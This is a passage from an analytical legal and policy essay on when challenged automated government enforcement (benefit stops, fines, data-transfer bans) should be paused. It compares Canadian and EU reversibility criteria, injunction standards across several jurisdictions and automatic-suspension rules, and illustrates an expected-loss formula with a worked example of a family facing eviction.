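Reversibility used to be more prominent in Canada's impact levels for automated decisions. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The current edition lists these alongside the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data. The 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the policy behind the tool, ranged from effects that are "reversible and brief" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the June 2025 amendment, kept this scale but combined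 it with severity, so that Level III covers high impacts that are difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* notes that the government also added more detailed questions about impacts to the tool.

On this wording, the invented family's situation fits Level I or II in week 2, when the harm is small and brief, and at least Level III by week 8. But a department grades the system as a whole, and does so before anyone has missed a payment. If the agency corrects most mistakes within a fortnight, an official could honestly describe the system's effects as short-term and likely reversible. The system would then have a moderate grade even though the family loses its home. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists one such grade, Level II with a score of 27 under the older tool, for a system that picks out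 benefit claims for recalculation.

The four descriptions are also worded as if severity, permanence and duration rise together. Robert Williams's detention was brief but irreversible, so none of them fits it well.

The scoring makes it difficult for irreversible harm to determine the result. Impact questions account for at most 52 of the 169 points, and reversibility and duration are only part of that. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would reach 31 per cent, or Level II. Real systems will also score points elsewhere, but for matters such as the sensitivity of the data. Departments that score at least 80 per cent on mitigation, which includes consultation and privacy measures, also get 15 per cent off their risk score. Officials who don't know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, so an agency that has never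 checked what happens to people after their benefits are stopped could get a lower risk score than one that has.

Under both the 2023 directive and the draft, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. Requiring a human decision could prevent some wrongful actions. Neither text links the level to a pause once someone has challenged a decision, although the draft would require timely and effective ways to challenge decisions at every level.

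### Reversibility in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses reversibility for a different purpose, to help decide which uses of AI count as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, and Article 7 allows the European Commission to add more based on eleven criteria in Article 7(2). Under point (i), the Commission considers how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, taking into account the technical means of doing so. Under the same point, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This wording still applies because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, changes Articles 6 and 10 but not Article 7.

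Under the first half of point (i), the family's outcome looks easy to reverse, because an official can change the record in the payment system and release the arrears. Even this may take longer than it sounds. In the SNAP case, when the US government offered partial payments, one of its officials expected some states to need from a few weeks to several months to adapt their software. Under the second half, from the first missed payment onwards, the outcome would not count as easy to reverse if the stop affects a fundamental right. It probably does, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to social and housing assistance for people without sufficient resources.

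This describes the family's situation more accurately than a moderate grade for the whole system would. It also prevents an agency from citing a working refund procedure as proof that no lasting harm occurs. Point (k), another of the criteria, is similarly strict because it considers whether the law offers effective redress but excludes claims for damages. Courts that refuse a pause because damages are available take the opposite approach.

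But point (i) gives the same answer in week 1 as in week 8, so an official cannot use it to decide which of 400 waiting families needs a pause today. It was meant for the Commission to apply to categories of systems, and Annex III already covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Both the Canadian and the European test leave out the date of the next jump in harm, which would matter most to the family. An agency could ask for that date on the challenge form. Many claimants would have a document to prove it, such as an eviction notice, a disconnection warning or a letter confirming a surgery appointment.

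### What happened to people who got their coverage back

Arkansas offers something close to a natural experiment on which harms remain after people get their coverage back. In June 2018 the state began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month, at first only through a website. Those who failed to do so for three months lost their coverage for the rest of the year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in spring 2019.

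Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020) surveyed low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three comparison states for *Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas*. Most of the lost coverage had returned by 2019. But of the people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid during the previous year, 50 per cent reported serious problems paying off medical debt, 56 per cent had delayed care because of the cost, and 64 per cent had delayed taking medication. All three figures were significantly higher than among people in Arkansas who had stayed on Medicaid throughout.

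The debts are a harm that new coverage does not undo. However, the percentages are self-reported, and people who lost coverage may already have been poorer or less organised. Although coverage returned across the state, some people in this group may still have been uninsured when they were interviewed.

A much larger study, *Interruptions in Medicaid Coverage and Risk for Hospitalization for Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Conditions* (Bindman, Chattopadhyay and Auerback, 2008), used records instead of interviews to follow 4.7 million Californian adults who had Medicaid at some point between 1998 and 2002. About 62 per cent had at least one interruption in coverage. The study counted hospital admissions for illnesses such as asthma and diabetes, which regular treatment can usually keep under control. The adjusted rate of these admissions was 3.7 times as high after an interruption as with continuous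 coverage, and 8.7 times as high in the first three months.

If even a small part of that increase comes from the interruption itself, a health coverage appeal that takes six months will often be decided after the worst of the harm. The study did not establish why people lost coverage, and someone whose life is in disarray may miss both a renewal form and a dose of insulin. It also did not establish whether people had other insurance. For both reasons, the size of the interruption's own effect is unknown.

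Neither study separated people who should have kept their coverage from those who were no longer eligible, and only the first group lost coverage wrongfully. Missing insulin presumably harms both groups in the same way, so the findings are still useful for estimating harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often coverage was ended wrongfully. Neither study observed people whose coverage continued during an appeal, who would provide the most direct evidence of what a pause achieves.

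### After compensation in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, much of the harm remained even after the government admitted its mistake and paid parents far more than it had taken. For years the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance from parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution or could not produce a document. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials classified a parent's conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, often with little basis, they also refused a repayment plan that took account of the parent's income, so a debt that might have grown slowly became unpayable at once.

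The government later promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it has recognised more than 40,000. It cancelled debts to public bodies and took over many private ones. Parents with greater losses can claim further compensation, and the children receive between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on their age. By the standard of *Sampson*, this is generous corrective relief. But it doesn't restore a house that a family had to sell, a career that ended or a marriage that broke up under the strain. Many parents also waited years more for their losses to be assessed.

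In 2022, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared families affected by the scandal with similar families and found no sign that becoming a victim had made child protection measures more likely. Families in difficulty were more likely both to get into trouble with the tax authority and to come to the attention of child protection services. This makes Palmiotto's claim that the scandal led the authorities to take children into care less certain. However, a comparison of averages cannot rule out that debt led to a child's removal in particular families, and any such families receive the payment of up to €10,000 per child only after years apart.

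## How should the harm of acting be weighed against the harm of waiting?

Whoever decides on a pause has to compare harm of this kind with the harm that waiting may do to other people, before anyone knows whether the enforcement action was right. Courts have developed tests for this comparison. The tests use most of the same factors but differ in how far severe harm can make up for a weak case.

### The American, English and European tests

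| | Strength of the case | Harm to the applicant | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Likely to succeed | Irreparable harm is likely | Harm to other parties, and the public interest |
| England | A serious question to be tried | Damages would not make up for it | Whether damages would protect the other side, then the balance of convenience |
| European Union | At least one argument that does not look unfounded | Serious and irreparable damage before the final ruling | Whether the applicant's interest outweighs the others |

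American judges consider the four factors listed in *Nken* when deciding whether to grant a stay. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) has nearly the same list for preliminary injunctions, which apply until the court decides the case. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, however strong the case. It rejected the lower courts' reasoning that a possibility of such harm was enough because the groups would probably win.

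Whether severe harm can make up for a weaker case is less settled. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepts "serious questions" about the merits if refusing the injunction would hurt the applicant far more than granting it would hurt the other side. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., described a similar sliding scale, in which an applicant with a low chance of success must show a proportionally greater irreparable injury. But the judge also called the lack of a substantial chance of success "arguably fatal". The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and four other states, has no such scale and reaffirmed in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) that applicants must show they are likely to succeed.

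English law gives harm more weight. In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), a patent dispute, the House of Lords told judges to check only that there is a serious question to be tried, rather than try the merits on written evidence, and then to consider damages. If money would later compensate the applicant for waiting, the judge normally refuses the injunction. If it would not, the judge considers whether the applicant's promise to pay damages would protect the other side. If doubt remains, the judge weighs the other consequences of granting or refusing the injunction, known as the balance of convenience. The relative strength of the two cases comes last, and counts only if one is clearly much stronger. An applicant with a modest case can therefore still obtain an injunction if the harm of waiting is severe and money could not compensate for it.

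The usual test for an interim injunction first asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy, which suits challenges to public authorities badly because damages are often unavailable to either side. In the second *Factortame* case (1990), about British restrictions on Spanish-owned fishing boats, the House of Lords therefore went almost straight to the balance of convenience and gave weight to the public interest in enforcing a law that appears valid. The court said that an authority should not normally be stopped from enforcing such a law unless the challenge looks firmly based.

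Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Amazon's Interim Relief to Suspend Obligations on Online Advertising Transparency* explains that the EU's three conditions must all be met. Even extreme harm therefore does not justify a pause if the challenge is plainly unfounded. But a single argument that appears at first sight to have some basis meets the condition on the merits, so the parties mostly contest urgency and the balance of interests.

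None of these tests fixes how much harm is enough to make up for a given amount of doubt.

### A rule for comparing the two errors

Law professor John Leubsdorf argued in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978) that a judge who rules early may be wrong about who will win, and so should choose the course with the smaller expected loss of rights that no later ruling can repair. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986).

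Adapted to enforcement, the formula needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the enforcement action is wrong, *A(T)* the irreversible harm of a wrongful action that lasts for a time *T*, and *W(T)* the irreversible harm of a wrongful pause of the same length. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The action was wrong (probability *p*) | The action was right (probability 1 − *p*) |
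|---|---|---|
| No pause | *A(T)* | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | *W(T)* |

Without a pause, the expected loss is *p* × *A(T)*. With a pause, it is (1 − *p*) × *W(T)*. The decider should therefore pause when

*p* × *A(T)* > (1 − *p*) × *W(T)*.

Solving for *p* shows that a pause is justified when *p* is greater than *W(T)* / (*A(T)* + *W(T)*). If a wrongful action and waiting would do equal harm, a pause is justified only if the action is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful action would do nine times as much harm as waiting, a pause is justified when the chance of error is above 10 per cent.

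The zero in the top right corner reflects a moral choice. A family that has correctly lost its benefit also skips meals, but the formula leaves out that hardship because lawmakers have accepted it. A legislature that wanted to spare such families some of the hardship could count part of it, and its officials would then pause enforcement more often.

### Four weeks or eight

In the example of the family whose benefit of 100 a week stopped, the irreversible harm reached 200 after four weeks and jumped to 6,000 in the eighth week, when the family lost its home. Suppose one in four such stops is wrong, so *p* = 0.25. If the agency keeps paying during the review and the stop turns out to have been right, it can recover 40 of each weekly 100 through later deductions, but it permanently loses the other 60.

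| Length of review | Expected loss without a pause | Expected loss with a pause | Better course | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | 0.75 × 240 = 180 | Act | 55% |
| 6 weeks | 0.25 × 450 = 112.50 | 0.75 × 360 = 270 | Act | 44% |
| 7 weeks | 0.25 × 700 = 175 | 0.75 × 420 = 315 | Act | 38% |
| 8 weeks | 0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500 | 0.75 × 480 = 360 | Pause | 7% |

The family, its evidence and the agency's budget are the same in the last two rows. The extra week reverses the answer because it takes the family past its eviction date. An official who looks only at the harm so far will see a loss of 700 at the end of week 7 and find no reason to pause.

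The official therefore has to estimate at the start how long the review will take, and needs to know the spread of review times as well as the average. Suppose that 80 per cent of reviews take four weeks and 20 per cent take eight. The average is 4.8 weeks, when the harm to the family is about 300. On that figure the expected loss is 75 without a pause and 216 with one, so the official would let the action continue. But one family in five will still be waiting in week 8, when the harm is 6,000. Averaging the harm instead of the time gives 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 1,360. A quarter of that is 340, more than 216, so the official should pause. An appeals office that publishes only its mean processing time leaves out the figure that matters most here, the share of cases that run past the date when the harm jumps.

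### Objections to the arithmetic

Many judges dislike putting numbers on such decisions. When Posner published his formula, Judge Luther Swygert objected in dissent that it would encourage lawyers to disguise their arguments as calculations. In 2026, nine of the fifteen judges on the full Fourth Circuit rejected another numerical approach. An earlier ruling by three of the court's judges had suggested that when a plaintiff must win on several independent issues, courts should multiply the chances together, so that a 75 per cent chance on each of five issues gives an overall chance of only 24 per cent. The nine judges doubted that anyone can tell a 75 per cent chance from one of 70 or 80, and pointed out that success on one issue often affects the odds on another.

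They are right about the multiplication, as automated decisions show. If five entries in a claimant's record all come from the same faulty payroll file, they are probably all wrong or all right together. But the rule doesn't need a precise *p*. For an eight-week review, the official needs to know only whether the chance of error exceeds 7 per cent, so estimates of 15 and 40 per cent lead to the same decision. Precision matters only when the estimate is close to the threshold, and there the two expected losses are nearly equal, so a wrong choice adds little expected loss. Posner himself offered the formula as an aid to analysis and not as a new legal standard. A judge who calls success "likely" is also estimating a probability, but in a form that is harder for others to check.

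It may also be impossible to estimate *p* even roughly, especially for a new system. Overturn rates are some evidence, but the file may contain better evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts the payroll record. An official with no information could set *p* at 0.5, and the rule would then be to choose the smaller irreversible harm. That is close to Lord Hoffmann's advice in *Olint*, and the family would get a pause if the official expected the review to take six weeks. An agency that has never measured its error rate should not be allowed to assume that the rate is low.

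A harder problem is that the harms may have no common unit. The example treats a loss to a poor family as equal to the same loss to a public agency, which few people would accept. If the official gives the family's losses three times the weight, the expected loss without a pause in a six-week review rises from 112.50 to 337.50, and pausing becomes the better choice. The formula can't be used to choose the weight, but trying different weights shows how much the decision depends on it. A legislature could then set the weight openly instead of leaving each caseworker to choose one. For harms such as a child's change of school, it may be easier to ask how serious the harm would have to be to change the decision.

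Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz argue in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (2005) that interim relief should lead people who are unsure of their legal rights to behave efficiently, and that minimising irreparable harm does not achieve this. That rule treats the parties' conduct as fixed, but a party who can obtain or resist an injunction without paying for the consequences has little reason to consider the other side's losses. Brooks and Schwartz would rely more on making the party who obtains an injunction pay for those losses if the claim fails.

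Their remedy works better between two companies than for a benefit claimant, who cannot offer security. But incentives do affect enforcement. If a pause is easy to obtain, some people will file hopeless challenges to gain time, which lengthens the queue and raises *T* for everyone. An agency that rarely has to pause has little reason to hurry its reviews, because the delay harms the people waiting. A pause shifts part of that burden to the agency, which can usually do more than the claimant to shorten the review. The formula leaves out both effects unless the decider accounts for how *p* and *T* change over time.

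### Keeping options open

The rule as stated also treats the decision as a single choice, but an official can revisit a case when more information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, analyses this kind of situation using the decision whether to develop wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but a flooded valley cannot become wild again. When the owner expects to learn more about the value of preserving the land, being able to act on that knowledge is worth something. Development should therefore have to meet a higher standard than a simple comparison of expected benefits, even for an owner who does not mind taking risks.

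Keeping a choice open has a value that economists call *option value*, and it often favours a pause. An agency that keeps paying a family during a review can still stop the benefit afterwards. But if it stops the benefit first and the family loses its home, checking a payslip later will not get the home back.

Keeping options open can also favour enforcement. Suppose an agency has withheld a lump sum because it suspects that the applicant is using a stolen identity. If a pause forces it to pay and the suspicion is correct, the money is gone by the next morning. Holding the payment for three days while someone checks the identity may do an honest applicant little lasting harm. The same reasoning applies to a driver with a series of serious speeding offences, because a later ruling cannot undo a fatal crash that happens during the pause. The argument therefore favours whichever course the decider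 can more easily reverse, whether that is pausing or enforcing. It applies only if someone will obtain new information in the meantime, which does not happen if the file sits unread for eight weeks.

If the review is certain to take eight weeks, the best plan for the family in the example is for the official to let the benefit stop for six weeks and then restart payments for the last two. Assuming the family's harm stays at 450 once payments resume, the expected loss is 0.25 × 450 + 0.75 × 120 = 202.50, compared with 360 for pausing from the start and 1,500 for never pausing.

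The plan depends on the payments restarting in time. If they don't, the family loses its home and the expected loss is again 1,500. Once the chance of this exceeds about 12 per cent, pausing at the start is better. The actual chance may be higher than that, because public agencies can be slow to correct payment records.

### What waiting costs on the roads

The example assigned the agency a modest loss of 60 a week. In other areas, stopping enforcement could lead to deaths, and the best evidence for this comes from traffic cameras. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies. Crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11 to 44 per cent near the cameras in the studies that counted them. None of the studies was a randomised trial. Authorities also tend to install cameras after an unusually bad period,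 when crashes would probably have fallen anyway, and not every study corrected for this. The direction of the effect is nonetheless consistent.

An experiment in Arizona comes closer to showing what happens when enforcement stops. In 2006 Scottsdale tried out speed cameras on a motorway for nine months, then suspended the programme. *Evaluation of automated speed enforcement on Loop 101 freeway in Scottsdale, Arizona* (Retting, Kyrychenko and McCartt, 2008) reports speeds before, during and after the trial. While the cameras were running, the odds that a vehicle exceeded the limit by at least 11 miles an hour fell by 88 per cent. Speeds rose again soon after the suspension. Drivers had evidently not formed a lasting habit, so the harm of waiting probably begins early in a pause of this kind.

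Kenya illustrates how large that harm could be. By the transport ministry's count for 2026, about 14 people a day died on the roads, or some 2,600 over the 181 days of the Kerugoya order. If automated fines could have prevented only 1 per cent of those deaths, halting them completely for that period would have led to about 26 more deaths. The true figure could be higher or close to zero, because the cameras cover major roads in Nairobi, the reviewed studies come from richer countries, and NTSA very probably continued to issue some fines. But a court asked to stop the whole system should want evidence on this point before deciding, and a refundable fine of KSh10,000 is a weak reason to risk additional deaths.

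Pausing one motorist's disputed fine does much less harm than stopping the whole system. The camera stays on, other drivers still expect a penalty, and the motorist must still pay if the challenge fails. If one recipient in a hundred disputes a fine, pausing those fines leaves the deterrent almost as strong as before. An authority that cites road deaths to oppose an individual pause is citing the harm of stopping the whole system.

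### Must the government prove that waiting is harmful?

Governments often argue that any interruption of their work is harmful. The US Supreme Court considered such a claim in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), a case about access to data rather than a fine or a benefit stop. The Social Security Administration, which runs the country's public pension and disability schemes, wanted to give staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) full access to its records. DOGE was a unit President Trump had created with the stated aim of modernising government technology. Two trade unions and a campaign group sued, arguing that the access broke privacy law.

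On 17 April 2025 a district court barred the access until it could decide the case. Its injunction still allowed DOGE staff who met the usual training and vetting requirements to use anonymised data, and to obtain particular identifiable records if they explained in writing why they needed them. The Fourth Circuit refused, by nine votes to six, to suspend the injunction during the appeal, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June. The majority listed the four *Nken* factors and said they favoured the government, but did not explain how.

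Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, dissented because the government had not shown that waiting would hurt it. The district judge had repeatedly asked why DOGE needed unrestricted access immediately and had received vague and contradictory answers. Jackson thought the government was claiming urgency only because it was unwilling to wait for the courts. Her view puts *W(T)* close to zero in the formula, in which case even a small risk of serious harm to the people in the database is enough to keep the injunction.

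The majority may have thought that the government would win, that access by a few officials did little harm, or that the restrictions did more harm than Jackson believed. We can't tell which from its order, so the decision is a poor guide for other judges, because these reasons would lead to different results in other cases. For example, if the majority ruled as it did because it expected the government to win, its order has little bearing on a case where the challenger is likely to win.

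The Fourth Circuit set the injunction aside in April 2026, when it decided the appeal itself. Judge Heytens, whose reasoning on this point only two colleagues joined, concluded that the challengers had not shown irreparable harm, because privacy law allows damages for intentional or wilful violations and a court could later order the staff to destroy the data. He relied on evidence from early 2025, which described a team of eleven people inside the government. By the time of the ruling, the government had admitted that DOGE had shared data through an unauthorised outside server, and that team members might have agreed to pass some of it to a political group. Heytens called the admissions alarming but applied the normal rule that an appeal must be decided on the evidence the district court had seen. That meant treating the harm as reversible on the basis of facts the government had since corrected,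 and an order to destroy files is much less useful if nobody knows who has copies.

How quickly an authority acts can be evidence of how harmful waiting would be. In the *League of Women Voters* case, the government asked to keep using a federal database for checking citizenship after a judge had ruled it unlawful. Judge Sooknanan of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused, noting that the government had waited nine days to make the request and had then given the court about a day and a half to decide it.

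### Amazon's advertising register

European judges have been more explicit about the harm of waiting, but they have not always agreed. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Amazon's shop as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that places extra duties on such platforms. Amazon challenged the designation and asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to suspend two duties in the meantime. These were to offer customers recommendations not based on profiling and to publish a searchable register of the shop's advertisements, including who paid for them, whom they targeted and how many people they reached.

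On 27 September 2023 the court's president refused to suspend Amazon's duty regarding recommendations. Wolters Kluwer reports that he was not convinced customers would leave, and that he held that losing market share counts as irreparable harm only under specific conditions, mainly if it threatens the company's existence. But he suspended the duty to publish the register, because competitors who had read Amazon's advertising strategies could not forget them, and winning the case later would not have undone the harm.

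This account of irreversible harm is sound, but it barely addresses the harm of waiting. On the Commission's appeal, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice ended the suspension. LNB News' *Court of Justice rejects order to suspend Amazon's VLOP obligation* (2024) records that he considered both Amazon's freedom to conduct business and the serious and irreparable harm it claimed. He accepted that Amazon's arguments were not baseless and that it would probably suffer such harm. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Online advertising* (2024), he still rejected Amazon's request because the suspension could have delayed the Act's protection of the public for years and Amazon had not shown that publishing the register would endanger its survival.

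The General Court did not decide the main case until 19 November 2025, when it dismissed Amazon's challenge (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *DSA*, 2025). Amazon told AFP that it intended to appeal (*EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025). If the first order had stood, the public would have gone without the register for nearly 26 months because of a challenge that failed. The Vice-President could not have known the result in March 2024, but he could foresee a long wait and was right to take it into account.

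### TikTok's data transfers

In Ireland the expected wait was much shorter, and the courts reached the opposite result. On 30 April 2025 the privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, found that TikTok had not adequately protected European users' data when it let staff in China view it remotely. The regulator fined the company €530 million and ordered it to stop the transfers within six months. Under Irish law, TikTok's appeal automatically paused the fine but not the transfer ban, so the company asked the High Court to pause the ban too.

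According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, TikTok argued that compliance would cost billions of euros, most of which it could not recover if it won. The regulator responded that the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users were at stake. Justice Mulcahy looked for the course with the least risk of injustice. He found the evidence of TikTok's losses robust and the harm to users far from certain. In November 2025 he granted the pause on condition that TikTok do what it could to have the appeal heard by March 2026, and that it tell users in plain language what the regulator had found. The deadline reduced *T*, and the notice reduced the harm of each month of waiting by letting users decide whether to stay.

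The regulator took the case to the Supreme Court, where it lost but obtained a stricter test for future cases. Irish courts had required only an arguable case before balancing the harms, under a 2012 ruling about deportation. Justice Murray held that this threshold is too low when a decision protects large numbers of people who are not in court. Matheson's *Raising the bar* explains that a company that wants to pause such a decision must normally have a strong case, one likely to succeed at trial. The judge then compares the company's irreparable harm with the damage to the public interest, and should rarely grant a pause that would jeopardise the protection of users.

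Unrecoverable compliance costs are not enough either. Murray calls them "a cost of conducting business in certain sectors of the economy", in a passage that Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* quotes. The company needs something more, such as a clear and substantial disproportion between its own loss and the effect of a pause on the public. A judge cannot convert the privacy of 159 million people into euros, but can often tell whether one side's loss is far greater than the other's. ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026) notes that Murray regarded such pauses as wholly exceptional.

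Murray did not decide whether TikTok had a strong case, because the High Court had by then heard the appeal and was about to rule. He thought the pause would have been justified if TikTok did have a strong case, because the risk to users was not significant, the effect on TikTok would have been "immense", and the regulator's order had allowed six months before it took effect. An authority that gives a company six months to comply will struggle to argue that a few more months are intolerable. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, the Supreme Court kept the pause in place until the High Court's judgment, which was a relatively short time away.

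The difference between the two Irish thresholds could be useful for automated enforcement. A claimant who wants to pause a decision to stop one person's benefit affects few other people and should need only an arguable case. A claimant who wants to switch off a country's speed cameras is asking the court to remove a protection from every road user, so requiring a strong case seems reasonable. The Irish judgment addresses neither situation, but its reason for raising the threshold applies to the cameras.

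Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate* reports that the High Court's ruling of 3 June 2026 rejected most of TikTok's arguments and upheld the findings that the company had broken the law. The regulator still had to reconsider the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). An enforcement action can thus rest on a correct finding and still impose the wrong burden, so the *p* in the formula has to be the probability that the particular burden is wrong. For example, an official who is almost certain that a motorist was speeding may have good reason to doubt that the motorist should lose a licence for it.

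## Which actions should stop automatically when someone challenges them?

When TikTok appealed, Irish law automatically paused its fine, as it does for every company in that position, but TikTok had to ask a judge to pause the ban on its data transfers. Agencies that automate enforcement need more rules that settle in advance whether a challenge pauses an action, because no official can weigh the harms separately in 10,000 cases a week.

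Existing rules differ in what triggers a pause, what it stops and who can end it early:

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Who can lift or refuse the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| German administrative courts | An objection or lawsuit | The decision, with large exceptions | The authority, with written reasons, though a court can restore the pause |
| US tax levies | A request for a hearing within 30 days of the notice | Seizure of property for that tax debt | A court, in limited circumstances |
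| Medicaid | A request for a hearing before the cut takes effect | The end or reduction of coverage | The agency, if the hearing shows that the dispute is only about law or policy |
| US federal contracts | A timely protest, usually by a losing bidder | The award and work under it | The head of the purchasing office, subject to a court |
| GDPR, Article 18 | A person disputes the accuracy of data | Most uses of those data | The organisation that holds the data, after checking them |
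| French *référé-suspension* | A judge's order, on request | The decision or some of its effects | The judge |

### Germany's exceptions

In Germany, challenging an administrative decision normally pauses it automatically. Section 80 of the VwGO (2026), the code for the country's administrative courts, applies this rule to both an objection to the authority and a later lawsuit. The person usually has a month to object. An authority that wants to act sooner must order immediate enforcement and, except in an emergency, explain in writing why the case cannot wait. The person can then ask a court to restore the pause. If the authority has already acted, the court can order it to undo what it did.

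The exceptions cover much of what agencies automate. An objection does not pause a demand for taxes, fees or official costs, an urgent order by a police officer, or any decision that a statute exempts. Statutes exempt the withdrawal of a driving licence for reaching eight penalty points and most decisions to cut or end basic income support for jobseekers. In asylum cases, the German Asylum Act's chapter on *Court proceedings* lets a lawsuit pause a decision automatically only in listed situations and sets a one-week deadline for some lawsuits. An official guide, *The Appeal Procedure Under the Administrative Court Rules*, says that several statutes have restricted the automatic pause.

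For taxes and fees, Germany therefore offers a pause on request. The authority should grant it if there are serious doubts about whether the demand is lawful, or if paying would cause undue hardship not justified by an overriding public interest. Either ground is enough, so a person facing such hardship does not also need a strong case. But they must normally ask the authority before going to court. The administrative court in Bayreuth (VG Bayreuth) rejected a request to pause property tax bills in its *Beschluss v. 06.03.2026* (2026) because the applicant had not met this requirement.

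People also make the opposite mistake of requesting a pause they already have. In VG Würzburg's *Unzulässiger Antrag im einstweiligen Rechtsschutzverfahren* (2023), an applicant asked the court to pause a bill for a fire brigade call-out. The judges explained that such a bill is not a public charge or cost in the sense of section 80, so the objection had already paused it. Billing software can easily state on each bill whether an objection pauses payment. According to the official guide, German decisions usually mention suspensive effect where it is possible.

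The difference between losing money and losing a livelihood explains some of the exceptions. A lawsuit against a tax demand does not pause the demand, but a lawsuit against a tax authority's ban on running a business or practising a profession does pause the ban, under the provision reproduced in Haufe's *Finanzgerichtsordnung § 69 Aussetzung der Vollziehung*. This fits the idea that an authority can refund money but cannot give back a closed business. The exemption for basic income support does not fit this idea, because the households that receive the support live on it.

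Much also depends on how easily the authority can lift the pause. In a case in JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, a Vienna job centre refused a man unemployment assistance for nearly four weeks. The same document contained a ruling on whether an appeal would suspend the refusal, under a provision that lets authorities exclude suspension. If software can add a paragraph excluding it to every letter, the automatic pause has no practical effect. Germany requires authorities to give written reasons for lifting the pause, which offers some protection if courts reject reasons that would fit any case.

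### A request to a French judge

In France, the person affected has to do much more. Service-Public.fr's *Dispute with the administration* (2021), a government guide, explains the *référé-suspension*, an urgent request to an administrative judge to suspend a decision. The applicant must have filed a separate challenge to the decision, show that suspending it is urgent and give substantial grounds for believing that it is unlawful. The judge can reject a non-urgent request without a hearing. Otherwise, the judge usually takes between a few days and a month to rule, and any suspension lasts until the court rules on the merits.

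The procedure doesn't require a lawyer, and a month is short compared with most appeals. But a family whose benefit has just stopped has to write two legal documents and attach copies of the decision and the challenge. The procedure suits a restaurant facing closure much better, because the restaurant has an accountant and probably a solicitor. Everyone else does benefit from having a judge consider the particular facts before the pause begins.

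The two countries differ less than they first appear to, because German taxpayers and jobseekers also have to request a pause. A German who objects to the closure of a restaurant gets one automatically unless the authority or a statute prevents it.

### American levies, health coverage and contracts

To collect a tax debt, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can seize wages, bank balances and other property, which is called a levy. Since 1998 the IRS has had to offer a *collection due process* hearing first. Section 6330 of the tax code requires written notice at least 30 days before the first levy for a tax period, and the taxpayer has 30 days to request a hearing. A request pauses the levy until the hearing and any appeals are over.

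The same provision also suspends the period in which the IRS may collect the debt, so nobody can escape payment by prolonging an appeal until that period expires. Only a court can lift the pause, and only during an appeal in which the tax debt itself is no longer in dispute. However, some levies need no prior hearing. According to a report republished by Tax Notes, a tax news service, these include levies on state tax refunds and federal contractors, some levies for employment taxes, and levies where waiting would put collection at risk. Taxpayers in these cases get a hearing within a reasonable time afterwards.

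Medicaid has a similar rule but gives people much less time. A state must normally give ten days' notice before it ends or reduces someone's coverage. If the person requests a hearing before the change takes effect, coverage continues until the ruling. If the request comes within ten days after the change, the state may restore coverage but usually does not have to. The state also does not have to offer a hearing if the only issue is a federal or state law that requires an automatic change for some or all recipients. That exception makes sense when a legislature has lowered an income limit, but it would be dangerous if an agency used it when its software had misapplied the limit.

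Courts have examined the power to lift an automatic pause especially closely in federal contracting, although federal contracts are not enforcement actions. If a losing bidder files a timely protest with GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the purchasing agency may not award the contract or let work begin. The head of the purchasing office can lift the pause by finding in writing that "urgent and compelling circumstances" do not allow the agency to wait.

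The US Navy used the override for a contract to maintain military housing in San Diego. In *DTH Management Group v. Kelso* (1993), a federal court in North Carolina blocked it. The Navy had written that maintenance was essential to the health and safety of military families. The judge accepted that somebody had to repair the houses, but the existing contractor could still do it. To justify the override, the Navy had to show why the new contractor's work could not wait. Otherwise almost any contract would count as urgent, and the automatic pause would rarely apply. He prohibited the award until GAO decided or 16 October, about ten weeks later, whichever came first.

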